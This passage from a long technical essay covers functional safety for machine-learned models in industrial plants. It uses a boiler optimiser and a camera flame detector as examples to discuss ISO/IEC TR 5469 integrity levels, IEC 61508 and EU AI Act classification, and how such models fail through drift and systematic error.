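This partly makes up for the missing traceability, since a reviewer can follow a hazard to a group of recordings and then to test results. However, TR 5469 warns that even a well-designed data set doesn't guarantee that training will produce the intended behaviour. Also, if the hazard analysis misses a scenario, the data set will probably miss it too.

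### Classifying three boiler models

The optimiser belongs at level C for the explosion hazard. TR 5469's example of level C is an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system, and the optimiser's new version raised the rate from 0.1 to 0.5 demands a year. If the optimiser is a large neural network, it is in class II at best. A small formula that engineers could check over its whole range might be in class I.

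Level C does not fit the carbon monoxide hazard well, because the burner protection system has no carbon monoxide trip that the optimiser could affect. If the factory relies on the air-ratio control to prevent the gas from forming, that control is a safety function and the optimiser inside it is at level A1. Adding an independent carbon monoxide trip would move the optimiser back to level C.

Running the optimiser on its own computer, with no way to send commands to the protection system, is not enough to justify level D. TR 5469 gives a software sandbox as an example of segregation, but a sandbox cannot stop the optimiser from affecting the protection system through the flame. The factory could justify level D if an independent limiter kept the air-fuel ratio in a range where the burner can neither lose its flame nor produce dangerous amounts of carbon monoxide.

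The camera-based flame detector is at level A1 if it replaces the conventional one. It would be at level C if the factory kept the conventional detector, wired the camera so that it could close the fuel valves but never hold them open, and didn't use the camera as a reason to test the conventional detector less often. TR 5469 assigns level C to any AI that clearly adds risk reduction and whose failure is not critical to reaching an acceptable risk. The added camera would still cause some unnecessary shutdowns, each followed by a restart, which is a risky moment for a gas burner.

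A model used only for design is the easiest to handle. Engineers might train a simulator of the boiler, use it to test thousands of thresholds for the low-air-flow trip, and choose one. The simulator is at level B1 because the trip acts automatically. Only the chosen threshold goes into the plant, and engineers can check it on the real burner and write it into the specification. TR 5469 allows them to treat validated knowledge of this kind under the existing standards. Retraining the simulator later does not affect the boiler unless somebody decides to change the threshold.

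### The next edition of IEC 61508 and ISO/IEC TS 22440

As a technical report, TR 5469 contains no requirements, so nobody can comply with it as they can with IEC 61508. It is also not a harmonised standard that can support a claim of compliance with the EU AI Act. Ladkin points out that courts and other outsiders still read such documents as evidence of how the profession thinks things should be done.

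The classes will soon matter more because the third edition of IEC 61508 uses them. Under IEC's draft scope for part 1, the standard applies on its own to class I software and in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440 to class II software, but it does not extend to class III. According to a note, the SIL concept can still apply to hardware that runs software of any class. A supplier could therefore truthfully advertise hardware as SIL 2 even if the standard does not cover the model running on it.

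According to IEC's list of changes, the 2025 draft of part 3 of the new edition covers AI only by referring to external guidance. A new annex covers "data driven systems", but its headings concern configurable parameters and tools and do not mention training.

According to IEC's catalogue entries, voting on part 1 (IEC, 2026) closed on 13 November 2026, and part 3 reached the final-draft stage in June. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date for the edition.

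TS 22440, the successor to TR 5469, has three parts. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* describes part 1 as containing requirements, which developers are to use together with the applicable functional safety standards. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes part 2 as guidance. Part 3 gives application examples. The series covers AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect people from an AI-controlled system, and AI as a development tool. This scope is close to that of TR 5469, except that the development tools now include AI that helps verify safety functions. BSI also lists general considerations on how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system.

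The series was still in draft in 2026. The entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* shows that the comment period on the committee draft closed on 11 April. A committee draft normally goes through further stages before publication, so the new IEC 61508 could appear before the document it relies on for class II. Developers would then know that there are additional requirements but have only drafts of them.

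An older document for machine builders, ISO/TR 22100-5 (2021), explains how to consider machine learning in the risk assessment required by ISO 12100, the basic standard on machinery safety. It covers machines whose learned behaviour stays within specified limits. It excludes machines designed to act beyond such limits with unpredictable effects, as well as AI in safety systems, such as safety sensors. The document could help with something like the optimiser, if fixed limits confined it, but not with the camera-based flame detector.

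### Ladkin's test case: adaptive control

Ladkin, whose F-15 example appeared earlier, objects that TR 5469 describes AI in a way that does not fit one of AI's oldest safety-critical uses. The text Ladkin quotes describes an AI system as a model, which holds knowledge about the application, combined with an algorithm, which uses the model and other inputs to produce something like a prediction. Ladkin compares the model to an oracle that the algorithm consults. The algorithm is ordinary software, so engineers can often check it with existing standards.

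In the 1990s, after an airliner lost all its normal flight controls, NASA tested an adaptive controller, a neural network, on an MD-11 jet. The network turned the pilots' usual commands into changes of engine thrust that steered the aircraft. It had learned before the flight and kept learning during it. Ladkin describes such a system as a control loop with an added model of the aircraft and its surroundings. The sensors feed this model, and the controller takes its information from it.

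Ladkin finds two mismatches in this loop that might be treated as special cases: the controller never queries the model, and it receives no inputs from elsewhere. Ladkin sees a bigger problem in the output, because a controller issues commands, not predictions. The controller also contains the neural network and can cause harm directly, so nobody could treat it like an ordinary software library. Ladkin concludes that TR 5469 does not cover adaptive control.

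The published text of TR 5469 resolves part of this criticism. It refers to a model and its parameters, whereas the version Ladkin quotes refers to an algorithm and a model, and it defines "AI model". With the new wording, the network's structure is the model and its learned numbers are the parameters that hold the knowledge, which describes an adaptive controller reasonably well. The objection about predictions was never strong, since both versions give a prediction only as an example of an output, as Ladkin acknowledges.

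According to a note in TR 5469, its diagram of the three stages leaves out the feedback loops of AI systems that are tightly bound into decisions or that change the real-world situation. The boiler optimiser is such a system, because when it cuts the air, the oxygen in the flue falls and the lower reading becomes part of its next input. Recorded readings with correct answers can show whether each cut was sensible in isolation, but it takes a simulator or a real boiler to find out whether a series of small cuts would smother the flame. TR 5469 does recommend simulation, but its four data criteria fit a detector much better than a controller. Under the offline rule, a network that learns in flight cannot qualify for levels A1 to C.

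### Whether a learned model may carry a safety function

Opponents of learned safety functions argue that if nobody can state what the model must do in every relevant situation, nobody can verify that it does so, and the claim to an integrity level under IEC 61508 has no basis. This argument applies to small, fixed models as well as to language models, which CISA and ASD's ACSC guidance advises against using for safety decisions. Ladkin notes that IEC 61508 has no way to handle software whose internal workings nobody can analyse, and that statistical evaluation of safety-related software is controversial.

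If a flame detector fails on each demand with probability p, and demands are independent, its chance of passing n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that p is below 0.01, the upper limit of SIL 2, a developer needs about 300 tests without a failure. SIL 3 needs about 3,000. Recorded video makes either number practical. But the calculation holds only if the tests are a random sample of the demands that the detector will meet in the plant. A collection of staged flame failures probably isn't, and 300 clips from one clean burner are so similar that they provide closer to one test's worth of evidence than 300.

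Supporters reply that some protective functions have no good conventional version. A laser scanner on a driverless truck makes it stop for anything in its path, whether a person or a pallet, and in a crowded warehouse the truck may stop so often that staff look for ways to bypass the scanner. Learned models recognise people among other objects far better than hand-written rules do. If the realistic alternative is relying on a tired driver to spot people, refusing the model for lack of a specification could leave people less safe.

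Ladkin's distinction between precise and vague domains helps to explain the disagreement. A domain is precise if questions in it have definite answers, and vague otherwise, though Ladkin argues that a model of a vague domain can still be accurate. Whether gas pressure exceeds a threshold is a precise question, but whether a shape is a person is much less so. TR 5469 gives the example of a developer who must detect every pedestrian and so has to decide in advance whether that includes people in wheelchairs, among many others. It adds that existing standards for protective sensors avoid some of this difficulty by specifying measurements, such as how many pixels must return a value within a given tolerance, whatever technology processes them. This makes part of the function testable, but the difficulty remains in the part the model learned, which is classifying the pixels as a person.

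In March 2018, an experimental Uber car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. As Ladkin recounts, the car's sensors had detected her, but the system kept changing and resetting its classification of her in the last five seconds before the collision. Uber had also disabled the automatic braking system that Volvo had built into the car. The case is good evidence against removing an independent safeguard because a learned system seems to do the same job, but weaker evidence against adding a learned detector to safeguards that stay in place.

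The two sides nearly agree on that arrangement. Opponents can accept a learned model at level C or D if a conventional safety function protects people from its errors and the plant credits the model with no risk reduction. TR 5469 suggests redesigning a system to reach level C when developers cannot build reliable tests for a model. Supporters also want level A1 to be available, subject to the class II conditions: a bounded operating domain, offline learning, data matched to the hazard analysis, and monitoring in use.

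The opponents have the better case on the boiler's flame. Ultraviolet and ionisation detectors respond directly to physical effects of the flame, and engineers know how they fail, so replacing one with a camera model would give up good evidence for little benefit. Detecting people in shared spaces is a stronger candidate for machine learning, at least at the lower integrity levels and where the plant controls the lighting and the routes. A factory that wants to remove its fence or scanner would still have to show that the model misses people no more often than its risk target allows, including people who are crouching, carrying a large box or lying on the floor.

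## How European law decides that a model is a safety component

An engineer can classify the boiler's optimiser by looking at one boiler house and the equipment that protects people there. Under the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the supplier must classify it before selling it, without knowing every boiler house that will use it. If the optimiser is a high-risk AI system, the supplier must manage its risks, check the quality of its training data, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it. If it isn't, the supplier has very few duties under the Act. An industrial model's classification usually depends on whether it is a "safety component".

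### Two routes to high-risk status

Article 6(1) of the Act deals with products. It applies to an AI system that meets both of these conditions:

- The system is a safety component of a product, or is itself a product, that falls under one of the EU safety laws listed in the Act's Annex I. These laws deal with lifts, pressure equipment, gas appliances, machinery and much else.
- The product needs a third-party conformity assessment, meaning that an outside body has to check it before sale.

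Some of the laws let manufacturers assess a product themselves if they follow harmonised standards, which are European standards that give a legal presumption of compliance. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), such a product meets the second condition whichever procedure its manufacturer chooses. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, added one exception. A product does not meet the condition if the only reason for the outside check is a risk unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.

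The other route, through Article 6(2) and point 2 of Annex III, doesn't depend on product law. It covers AI systems intended as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of electricity, gas, water or heating.

The high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to products. Legislators postponed these dates from 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, partly because the necessary standards were late. According to European Parliament Research's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

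An AI system already on the market when the rules start is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the exemption extends to new units of the same type. The supplier could therefore launch the optimiser in 2027 and keep selling it after August 2028, as long as no retrained version counts as a significant design change. Systems intended for public authorities, such as a city's waterworks, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

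### The definition before and after the amendment

The 2024 text of Article 3(14) defines a safety component as a part of a product or AI system that "fulfils a safety function for that product or AI system", or whose failure or malfunctioning "endangers the health and safety of persons or property". These are the purpose test and the consequence test that engineers use. The text didn't define a safety function.

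The European Parliament and Council kept both tests word for word and added a definition. The component's intended purpose must now be "to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety of persons or property". According to Recital 7, part of the explanatory text at the start of the amending regulation, the legislators thought the old definition was unclear and could make too many systems high-risk.

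Under Recital 7, the provider, here the supplier, determines the intended purpose. The recital excludes from safety components any systems meant solely for user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation or convenience, as well as quality control unrelated to safety. Building a model into a regulated product does not by itself give the model a safety function.

Recitals only help to interpret a law, but the legislators also wrote the exclusion into Article 6, in new paragraphs 1a and 1b. Under paragraph 1a, AI systems "solely used for non-safety related aspects" of those same activities are not safety components. Under paragraph 1b, however, systems whose failure or malfunctioning "would endanger health and safety shall qualify as safety components", even if paragraph 1a would otherwise exclude them.

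The consequence test therefore still applies in full where people could be hurt. Its application is less certain where only property is at risk, because paragraph 1b does not mention property. Suppose an optimiser lets the flue gas of an unattended boiler get so cold that acid condenses and corrodes the chimney. Under Article 3(14) this failure endangers property, so the optimiser is a safety component. The supplier could answer that the optimiser is used solely for performance optimisation, so paragraph 1a excludes it, and that paragraph 1b does not reverse the exclusion. A regulator could reply that a model that can wreck a chimney is not confined to "non-safety related aspects". Both arguments are plausible, and only the EU's Court of Justice could settle the question.

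### How the Commission would apply the test to products

The European Commission published its draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, about seven weeks before the legislators signed the amendment. The consultation ran until 23 June. In September, the Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* web page still linked to the draft. The Commission acknowledges that even the final guidelines will not be binding.

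For products, the amendment changes little in the draft. The Commission had already defined a safety function by the provider's intended purpose, in almost the words that the legislators adopted. Its list of safety functions is broad:

| Function in the draft | Possible example in a boiler house |
|---|---|
| Detect situations that may lead to harm | A model that recognises an unstable flame |
| Detect a need for maintenance that would be dangerous to neglect | A model that finds wear in a fuel valve |
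| Prevent harm | A model that blocks start-up if readings are abnormal |
| Supervise or control another system that performs a safety function | A model that checks the flame detector |
| Control or limit harm | A model that lowers the firing rate as pressure rises |
| Reduce the consequences of harm | A model that triggers a safe stop |

The functions that don't make a model a safety component are much the same as those in recital 7. The Commission's examples include handling bills, monitoring service quality, and optimising efficiency where a failure would not directly put anyone at risk.

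For the consequence test, the European Commission interprets "failure" broadly to include wrong outputs, drift, late responses and classification errors that lead to dangerous control decisions. This partly addresses the case of an optimiser whose software runs correctly but chooses a dangerous air-fuel ratio. The danger must be more than theoretical, and it must arise in the product that contains the model. A failure endangers people if it increases a hazard, for example by keeping a product in an unsafe state or preventing a protective response. Financial loss and inconvenience don't count as danger.

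The European Commission gives the example of an AI system that optimises combustion in household gas appliances. Its purpose is to save energy, which is not a safety function, but it is a safety component if the appliance's design means that its failure could produce carbon monoxide or cause a fire or explosion. A system that only schedules heating around a family's habits is not a safety component, because at worst it would leave them cold or raise their bill. Similar reasoning applies to a model that times the closing of lift doors, and to one that reduces chemical use on a farm but might spray people nearby.

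A supplier has much less control over the consequence test than over the purpose test. The supplier writes the instructions and sales materials that establish a product's intended purpose, so it can describe the product as an energy saver. That description does not change the evidence for the consequence test, which is the system's design and an analysis of how it fails.

### Narrower conditions for infrastructure

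For infrastructure, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) set a narrower test. The law firm McCann FitzGerald, in McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), reduces it to three conditions, all of which must hold:

- The system is intended as a safety component.
- Its use concerns the running of one of the listed kinds of infrastructure.
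- A national government has designated the operator as a critical entity under the EU's Critical Entities Resilience Directive.

Because of the third condition, the same model running on identical pumps could be high-risk at one water company but not at another. The supplier might not know which company's copy is high-risk, because operators don't have to reveal that they have been designated. The Commission suggests that a designated operator could require compliance with the high-risk requirements in the purchase contract without giving the reason. A supplier could also build every copy to meet those requirements.

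The Commission also reads the first condition strictly. It would count only a system that directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure by performing one of six safety functions, which resemble the product list. A system that only informs, supports or optimises is outside the scope. Assessors should also consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm.

This reading leaves out the consequence test. The Commission gives the example of a model that forecasts imbalances on a power grid. It accepts that forecast errors could affect grid stability and disrupt the electricity supply, yet it excludes the model because there is no direct link to harm. That was already hard to reconcile with the 2024 definition, under which a dangerous failure was enough to make a model a safety component, and it is harder to reconcile with paragraph 1b, which applies to the whole Act, including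 Annex III. A supplier now has to ask whether a wrong forecast would endanger health and safety, even if the model was not designed for safety. A short imbalance that reserve plants correct probably wouldn't endanger anyone, but one that cut power to a hospital might.

Article 6(3) also exempts some Annex III systems from high-risk status, for instance those that only prepare material for someone else's assessment. McCann FitzGerald expects this exemption to make little difference for infrastructure, because a system that directly protects a plant does more than a preparatory task.

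### Testing the line on pairs of examples

The European Commission illustrates its infrastructure test with short examples. Several of them describe similar systems but reach opposite results:

| Subject | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Anomalies in grid data | Detection that supports decisions about load distribution, grid stability or shutdown | Detection that gives operators something to check or helps improve the grid later; early warnings of outages |
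| Maintenance | Detecting worn parts that could cause physical harm if nobody replaced them | Predicting maintenance for roads or gas pipelines |
| Monitoring | A pressure sensor in a water network | A gas pipeline monitor; a patrol robot in a heating plant |

**Grid anomalies.** Timing alone doesn't separate the high-risk detector from the excluded one. The high-risk detector supports human decisions while the grid is running, and the excluded one can supply lessons for later, but the European Commission also excludes a model that warns the control centre of an approaching outage so that operators can switch loads in time. Its reasons are that the model doesn't act by itself and is only one precaution among several. The high-risk detector doesn't act by itself either, so a grid company whose model flags odd readings to the control room could find its case on both lists. The Commission repeats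 both entries on its web page without explaining the difference.

Within a single chapter, the Commission counts detecting a need for maintenance as one of the six safety functions but excludes maintenance models for roads and pipelines. For the pipeline, it explains that the existing safety systems continue to work independently. One way to resolve this contradiction is to treat a wear detector as a safety component only if nothing else would prevent the accident, but the definition of the function contains no such condition.

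The Commission excludes the patrol robot because it can only detect problems and cannot intervene. The water-pressure sensor can't intervene either, yet the Commission counts it as a safety component, with little explanation except that it fits the definition. If detection alone never counted, the Commission would have to exclude the sensor too, along with the first of the six functions, which is monitoring for dangerous situations.

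The presence of other protection explains more of these results than anything else in the draft, but not all of them. The Commission classifies a model that spots overweight vehicles on weak bridges as high-risk, although it describes the model as an additional safeguard that isn't needed to manage the bridge, and compares it to an emergency button. Yet among the road examples, it excludes the maintenance model because that model is one additional safeguard among others.

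Besides whether a backup exists, engineers would want to know how often it fails on demand and whether it shares a sensor with the model, as the boiler's low-oxygen trip did with the optimiser. The final guidelines would be much easier to apply if a backup counted only when it was independent and tested.

### The boiler optimiser under the old and new wording

Steam boilers fall under the EU's pressure equipment law, which requires an outside assessment for all but the lowest hazard category. Suppose that the food factory's boiler needs one, and that its manufacturer sells it with the burner and the optimiser as one assembly. The optimiser then meets the second condition of Article 6(1), and the remaining question is whether it is a safety component:

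| Question | 2024 wording | 2026 wording |
|---|---|---|
| Does it have a safety function? | Probably not, since its purpose is to save gas, but the Act had no definition | No, because the supplier doesn't intend it to reduce risks |
| Does an exclusion for optimisers apply? | There was none | Perhaps, under paragraph 1a |
| Could its failure endanger people? | Yes, through carbon monoxide | Yes, and paragraph 1b overrides any exclusion |
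| Result | Safety component | Safety component |

The entry "perhaps" depends on what "non-safety related aspects" means. If the phrase refers to what a model controls, the exclusion never applies to this optimiser, because the air-fuel ratio affects both the gas bill and the amount of carbon monoxide. If it refers to the supplier's aim, the exclusion applies at first, but paragraph 1b then cancels it. The optimiser is not excluded on either reading, so the new wording gives the supplier one more argument, though it shouldn't succeed.

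An independent carbon monoxide trip would make the classification harder to decide. In the Commission's gas-appliance example, the result depends on the product's design, so a trip built in by the manufacturer should count in the supplier's favour. Neither the Act nor the draft states how reliable the trip must be. A trip that the factory adds later is not part of the product that the supplier classified. The supplier could cover such a trip by making it a condition of use, since the intended purpose includes the conditions stated in the instructions. It would then have a legal reason to refuse installation in the bakery's cellar, which has no trip.

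The explosion hazard could keep the optimiser in the high-risk category even with a carbon monoxide trip. The bad version of the optimiser, which blew out the flame five times as often as before, made an explosion more likely even though the burner protection system worked. If endangering people means increasing a hazard, as it does in the draft, this version endangered them. A supplier could object that almost any controller near a burner would then be a safety component, because every controller places some demands on the protection behind it. The law has no equivalent of the tolerable frequency that engineers use to decide when such an increase matters.

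Selling the optimiser separately would not necessarily avoid the rules. According to the European Commission, an AI system can be high-risk under Article 6(1) even if it reaches the customer as an add-on, a software update or a remote service.

The infrastructure route does not apply to the factory, because point 2 of Annex III does not list food production. A district heating company could use the same boiler and be a designated critical entity. Its optimiser would fall outside Annex III under the draft, because it only optimises, but inside under paragraph 1b, for the same reason as in the factory. The product route would be open under either reading, so the heating company's optimiser could be high-risk regardless, but the choice of route would affect when the duties begin.

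### Machinery moves to its own rules

High-risk AI in products covered by Section A of the AI Act's Annex I, such as pressure equipment and lifts, must meet the Act's requirements directly. For Section B products, which include aircraft and cars, the requirements come through each sector's own law. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council moved machinery from Section A to Section B.

Article 6(1) still determines which AI in machinery is high-risk, but the requirements will come from the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, which applies from January 2027. The Commission has to add them through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers given by Parliament and the Council. Either can block such an act within two months, or within four if one of them extends the period.

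The delegated acts must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those on risk management, data and human oversight. They must also reflect its rules on quality management, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. The acts are due to apply by 2 August 2028, when the AI Act's own rules take effect for other products. The amendment sets no earlier deadline for adopting them, so manufacturers could see the final text only shortly before they have to follow it. Until machinery standards for AI exist, manufacturers may rely on the AI Act's harmonised standards, most of which are also unfinished.

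The Machinery Regulation defines a safety component more narrowly. The component must be designed or intended for a safety function, be placed on the market separately, and not be needed for the machine to run. The boiler's optimiser would not meet the first condition. The delegated acts will use the AI Act's classification instead, so the Machinery Regulation will contain duties based on two meanings of "safety component".

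### "Self-evolving behaviour" and frozen models

Annex I of the Machinery Regulation lists, in two parts, the machinery products that may need a third-party assessment. Products in Part A always need one. Manufacturers of Part B products may do the assessment themselves if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. The European Commission interprets the AI Act to mean that products in both parts meet the Act's third-party condition.

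Part A includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions, as well as machinery with such systems built in. It is unclear whether this includes a model whose parameters stay fixed after installation.

A frozen model probably doesn't have "self-evolving behaviour" under the Machinery Regulation, because it always gives the same output for the same input. Another provision supports this reading, since it requires manufacturers to consider hazards from behaviour that is meant to evolve after the machine is on the market. The drafting history supports it too. The Commission's 2021 proposal would have listed all software ensuring safety functions, including AI systems, but the legislators narrowed this to components with self-evolving behaviour.

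One argument for including frozen models is that the words "partially" and "machine learning" would add little if the category covered only systems that keep learning in use, which are rare in safety functions. Another is that the reasons for wanting an outside check also apply to frozen models, whose training data can be just as poor and whose workings can be just as hard to inspect. These are good reasons to change the category, but they don't fit its present wording well.

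Remote retraining is a borderline case. If a supplier retrains a model every month and someone there decides to release each version, the model changes, but its behaviour isn't obviously *self*-evolving. If software collected the data, retrained the model and installed it without anyone's approval, the system as a whole would be self-evolving, even though the parameters stayed fixed between updates. A supplier that wants to stay out of Part A therefore has a legal reason to have a person approve each release.

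The narrow reading affects some models more than others. A camera sold separately to stop a robot when someone approaches would still be high-risk, because Part B lists devices that detect people. Its manufacturer might avoid an outside assessment, however. A frozen model built into an industrial oven to shut off the gas when it predicts overheating would not be high-risk, even though its only purpose is to protect people. Ovens are not on either list, so the model would not meet the third-party condition.

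The same gap affects optimisers. If the food factory put the boiler's optimiser on a gas-fired baking oven, the optimiser could starve the flame of air and produce carbon monoxide, as it could on the boiler. But the oven is normally machinery, and an optimiser that only saves gas doesn't ensure a safety function, so it isn't in Part A even if it keeps learning. It would therefore not be high-risk on the oven, although it would be on the boiler. The oven would still have to meet the Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements, including those for its control system.

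### The dispute over the machinery change

The European Parliament and Council justify the move in recital 42 by the overlap between the two regulations and the specific nature of the machinery sector. They wanted to simplify the rules while keeping the level of protection consistent with the AI Act. The move appeals to industry because a manufacturer can deal with one set of requirements and one assessment for a machine, whether or not it contains AI. A single assessment may also improve safety, because an assessor who looks at the robot, its guards and its vision model together is more likely to notice that one of them depends on another.

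Trade unions objected to the change. Workers have an interest in the outcome because they work beside the machines, and two features of the amendment give them reason for concern.

The protection for machinery depends on delegated acts that the Commission has yet to write. The legislators told the Commission to keep protection consistent with the AI Act, but they didn't say what would apply if the acts were late. Manufacturers of lifts and pressure equipment will have to meet the AI Act's requirements on 2 August 2028 regardless. If the delegated acts were not ready by then, machinery manufacturers would have to meet only the Machinery Regulation's existing requirements, which are weaker but do cover control systems and some risks from machine learning.

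The other concern is that the Commission's delegated acts don't have to reflect Article 26 of the AI Act, which sets duties for organisations that use high-risk AI. For example, employers must inform affected workers and their representatives before using such a system at the workplace. Article 26 no longer applies directly to AI that is high-risk only because it is part of a machine. Other EU law partly fills the gap by obliging employers to inform and train workers about their equipment, but it doesn't single out AI. Under the AI Act, the factory would have to tell its boiler operators about a high-risk optimiser before switching it on, but it would have no such duty towards the people who work beside a robot with a learned vision system.

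## How a learned model fails, and what unknown training data hides

Engineers and regulators both classify the boiler's optimiser by the harm its failure could cause, but a learned model seldom fails the way a valve does. The optimiser's parameters cannot wear out or stick, and if the supplier never changes them, the optimiser will still compute the same setpoint from the same readings in ten years. That setpoint can still be wrong on the first day, or become wrong later because the boiler has changed.

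### Errors that only look random

If wear makes one fuel valve stick, a second valve will probably still close, because random hardware failures seldom affect both at once. A second copy of the optimiser does not help in the same way, because both copies compute the same bad setpoint from the same readings. The error is a systematic failure caused by the training data or the training objective, and it recurs whenever the same readings do. Operators may mistake it for a random fault because those readings appear and disappear as the weather and the steam load change.

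Let E be the set of readings for which a model version's output is unacceptable. As long as the model stays the same, so does E. The error rate is the probability that the plant's readings, X, fall in that set:

error rate = P(X ∈ E)

This probability depends on the plant as well as the model. Suppose the optimiser always errs while the burner is starting from cold, and never otherwise. If cold starts make up 0.1% of the minutes in the supplier's test data, the supplier will measure an error rate of 0.1%. A bakery that lights its boiler every morning might spend 2% of its minutes on cold starts. Its error rate would be 20 times higher, and all the errors would fall in the same half-hour of the day.

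CISA and ASD's ACSC note that engineers usually build randomness into language models, so that the same question can get different answers. The randomness makes a pattern of errors harder to see but doesn't remove its cause.

A shared flaw also changes how accidents are spread over time. If 300 factories each have a valve that fails dangerously 0.01 times a year, together they have about three failures a year, nearly always on different days. Suppose instead that all 300 run the same optimiser, and that it gives the burners too little air during a kind of cold spell that reaches every site once in a hundred years. The average is still three failures a year, but all 300 boilers fail on the same night and none fail in the other 99 years. A mild year without failures at any of the sites is therefore almost no evidence of how the optimiser will behave in the cold spell.

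The same thing can happen inside a single system. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of models that predict the consequences of actions, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn of common-mode failure when one system both proposes and evaluates actions. If the two parts share data or internal representations, the evaluation can miss a mistake in the proposal.

### Distribution shift and drift

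Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (2025) distinguishes two forms, which call for different responses. Write x for the readings and y for the correct answer:

- In covariate shift, P(x) changes. The boiler has its first winter at −15 °C, and the training data stop at freezing point.
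- In concept drift, P(y | x) changes. The burner nozzle wears, so an air-fuel ratio that used to burn cleanly now produces carbon monoxide, although the optimiser's inputs look the same as before.

A plant can detect covariate shift by comparing its readings with the training data, if it has that data. Detecting concept drift usually needs correct answers to compare with the model's outputs, and these are scarce in industry. For the boiler, the correct answer would come from a carbon monoxide measurement, which the factory doesn't have.

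Drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as the process, sensors or operation change, often results from normal plant operation. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026) lists ageing equipment, variable materials, degraded sensors and new process settings among the causes. According to *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation* (2026), repairs and changes of control policy can also make a validated soft sensor less accurate. A soft sensor is a model that estimates a quantity, such as concentration, that no instrument measures continuously.

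Some drift is predictable enough for a plant to plan for. *BALLAST* (2026) describes a security system that checks actions in advance on a simulated copy of a plant. The researchers made the copy's pumps differ more and more from the plant's, as they would if the real pumps wore down and nobody updated the copy. Beyond a difference of about 15%, the copy needed retraining. Maintenance guides treat this kind of wear as a normal operating condition, so no fault report would warn anyone that the copy had passed that limit.

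The clearest evidence of how much accuracy a model loses in practice comes from SWaT, a small working water-treatment plant that researchers built for security experiments. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (Koistinen, Hellsten and colleagues, 2026) describes an anomaly detector trained on a week of normal operation from 2015. With its threshold set to allow about one false alarm every three hours, the detector caught 20 of the 41 attacks staged that year. On six days of normal operation from 2017, it raised three to four false alarms an hour. These came repeatedly from one sensor and a few others, a pattern typical of systematic failure.

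The researchers tried two repairs. Resetting the threshold with 2017 data brought false alarms back to an acceptable level, but the detector then missed attacks staged in 2019. A new detector trained on the 2017 data had the same problem. The researchers suspect that someone had changed the testbed's configuration in the meantime, which would be concept drift. The 2019 test included only six attacks in July and five in December, too few to estimate the detection rate precisely.

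*CANDI* (Kim, Mok and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of shift on SWaT with the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are true with the share of attacks that the detector finds. A perfect detector scores 1. If 12% of readings come from attacks, a detector that flags every reading scores about 0.21. The paper's unchanged detector scored 0.29 at the strictest threshold, and a version that adapted to the new data scored 0.75. However, the probability that the detector rated an attack reading as more abnormal than a normal one rose only from 0.83 to 0.89. This suggests that the unchanged detector still ranked readings fairly well and that most of the loss came from a threshold that no longer fitted. Resetting the threshold could have fixed much of that, but the results from 2019 show that resetting isn't always enough.

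The damage also varies a lot between faults. Sun and Fink (2025), in *Continuous Test-time Domain Adaptation for Efficient Fault Detection under Evolving Operating Conditions*, trained a detector on 3,000 normal readings from a test facility that pumps air and water through pipes, then tested it under other operating conditions. When the facility's staff diverted the flow, the unchanged detector had an F1 score of 0.11 and separated faulty from normal readings no better than chance. With a correction module trained on 500 more normal readings, the score was 0.69. A blocked air line was much easier to detect, and every method compared did well on it. A supplier that tested only with blocked air lines would therefore have missed the problem.

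Sun and Fink point out that if a detector adapts to incoming readings during use, it may come to treat a developing fault as normal. One of the standard adaptation methods they tested lowered the F1 score for detecting an air leak from 0.62 to 0.36.

### Wrong outputs without a fault signal

Failures in conventional instruments are often easy to detect. Many industrial sensors send readings as a current between 4 and 20 milliamps, so a controller can detect a broken wire by the absence of current. But a learned model that receives readings unlike any in its training data still produces a number, usually one that looks ordinary.

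A model's stated confidence is of limited help. Suppose that a camera network computes a score z for each image of the burner and converts it to a probability of flame:

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A score of z = 0 gives 50%, and z = 7 gives 99.9%. In a simple model, z grows with an image's distance from the line that separates the "flame" examples from the "no flame" examples. Glowing brickwork that is brighter than anything in the training data can lie far from the line on the flame side, so the network can give it 99.9% without ever having classified a similar image correctly.

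An optimiser makes this worse because, as Wang and colleagues note, it can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. Suppose that 20 candidate air-fuel ratios are equally efficient, and that the model's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. The optimiser picks the ratio with the highest estimate, which will be about 0.9 points too high on average, even if the model is unbiased across all 20 ratios. On a real boiler, the errors are probably largest at low air flow, where the old controller seldom operated and the savings look greatest.

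### Fifty-three false alarms for one fault

Suppose the factory installs a detector that classifies each minute of the boiler's operation as normal or faulty. It wrongly flags 0.01% of normal minutes, so it is right about them 99.99% of the time. A year has 525,600 minutes:

525,600 × 0.0001 ≈ 53 false alarms a year

If the boiler has one real fault a year and the detector catches it, the share of alarms that are true is

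1 / (1 + 53) ≈ 0.019, or about 2%

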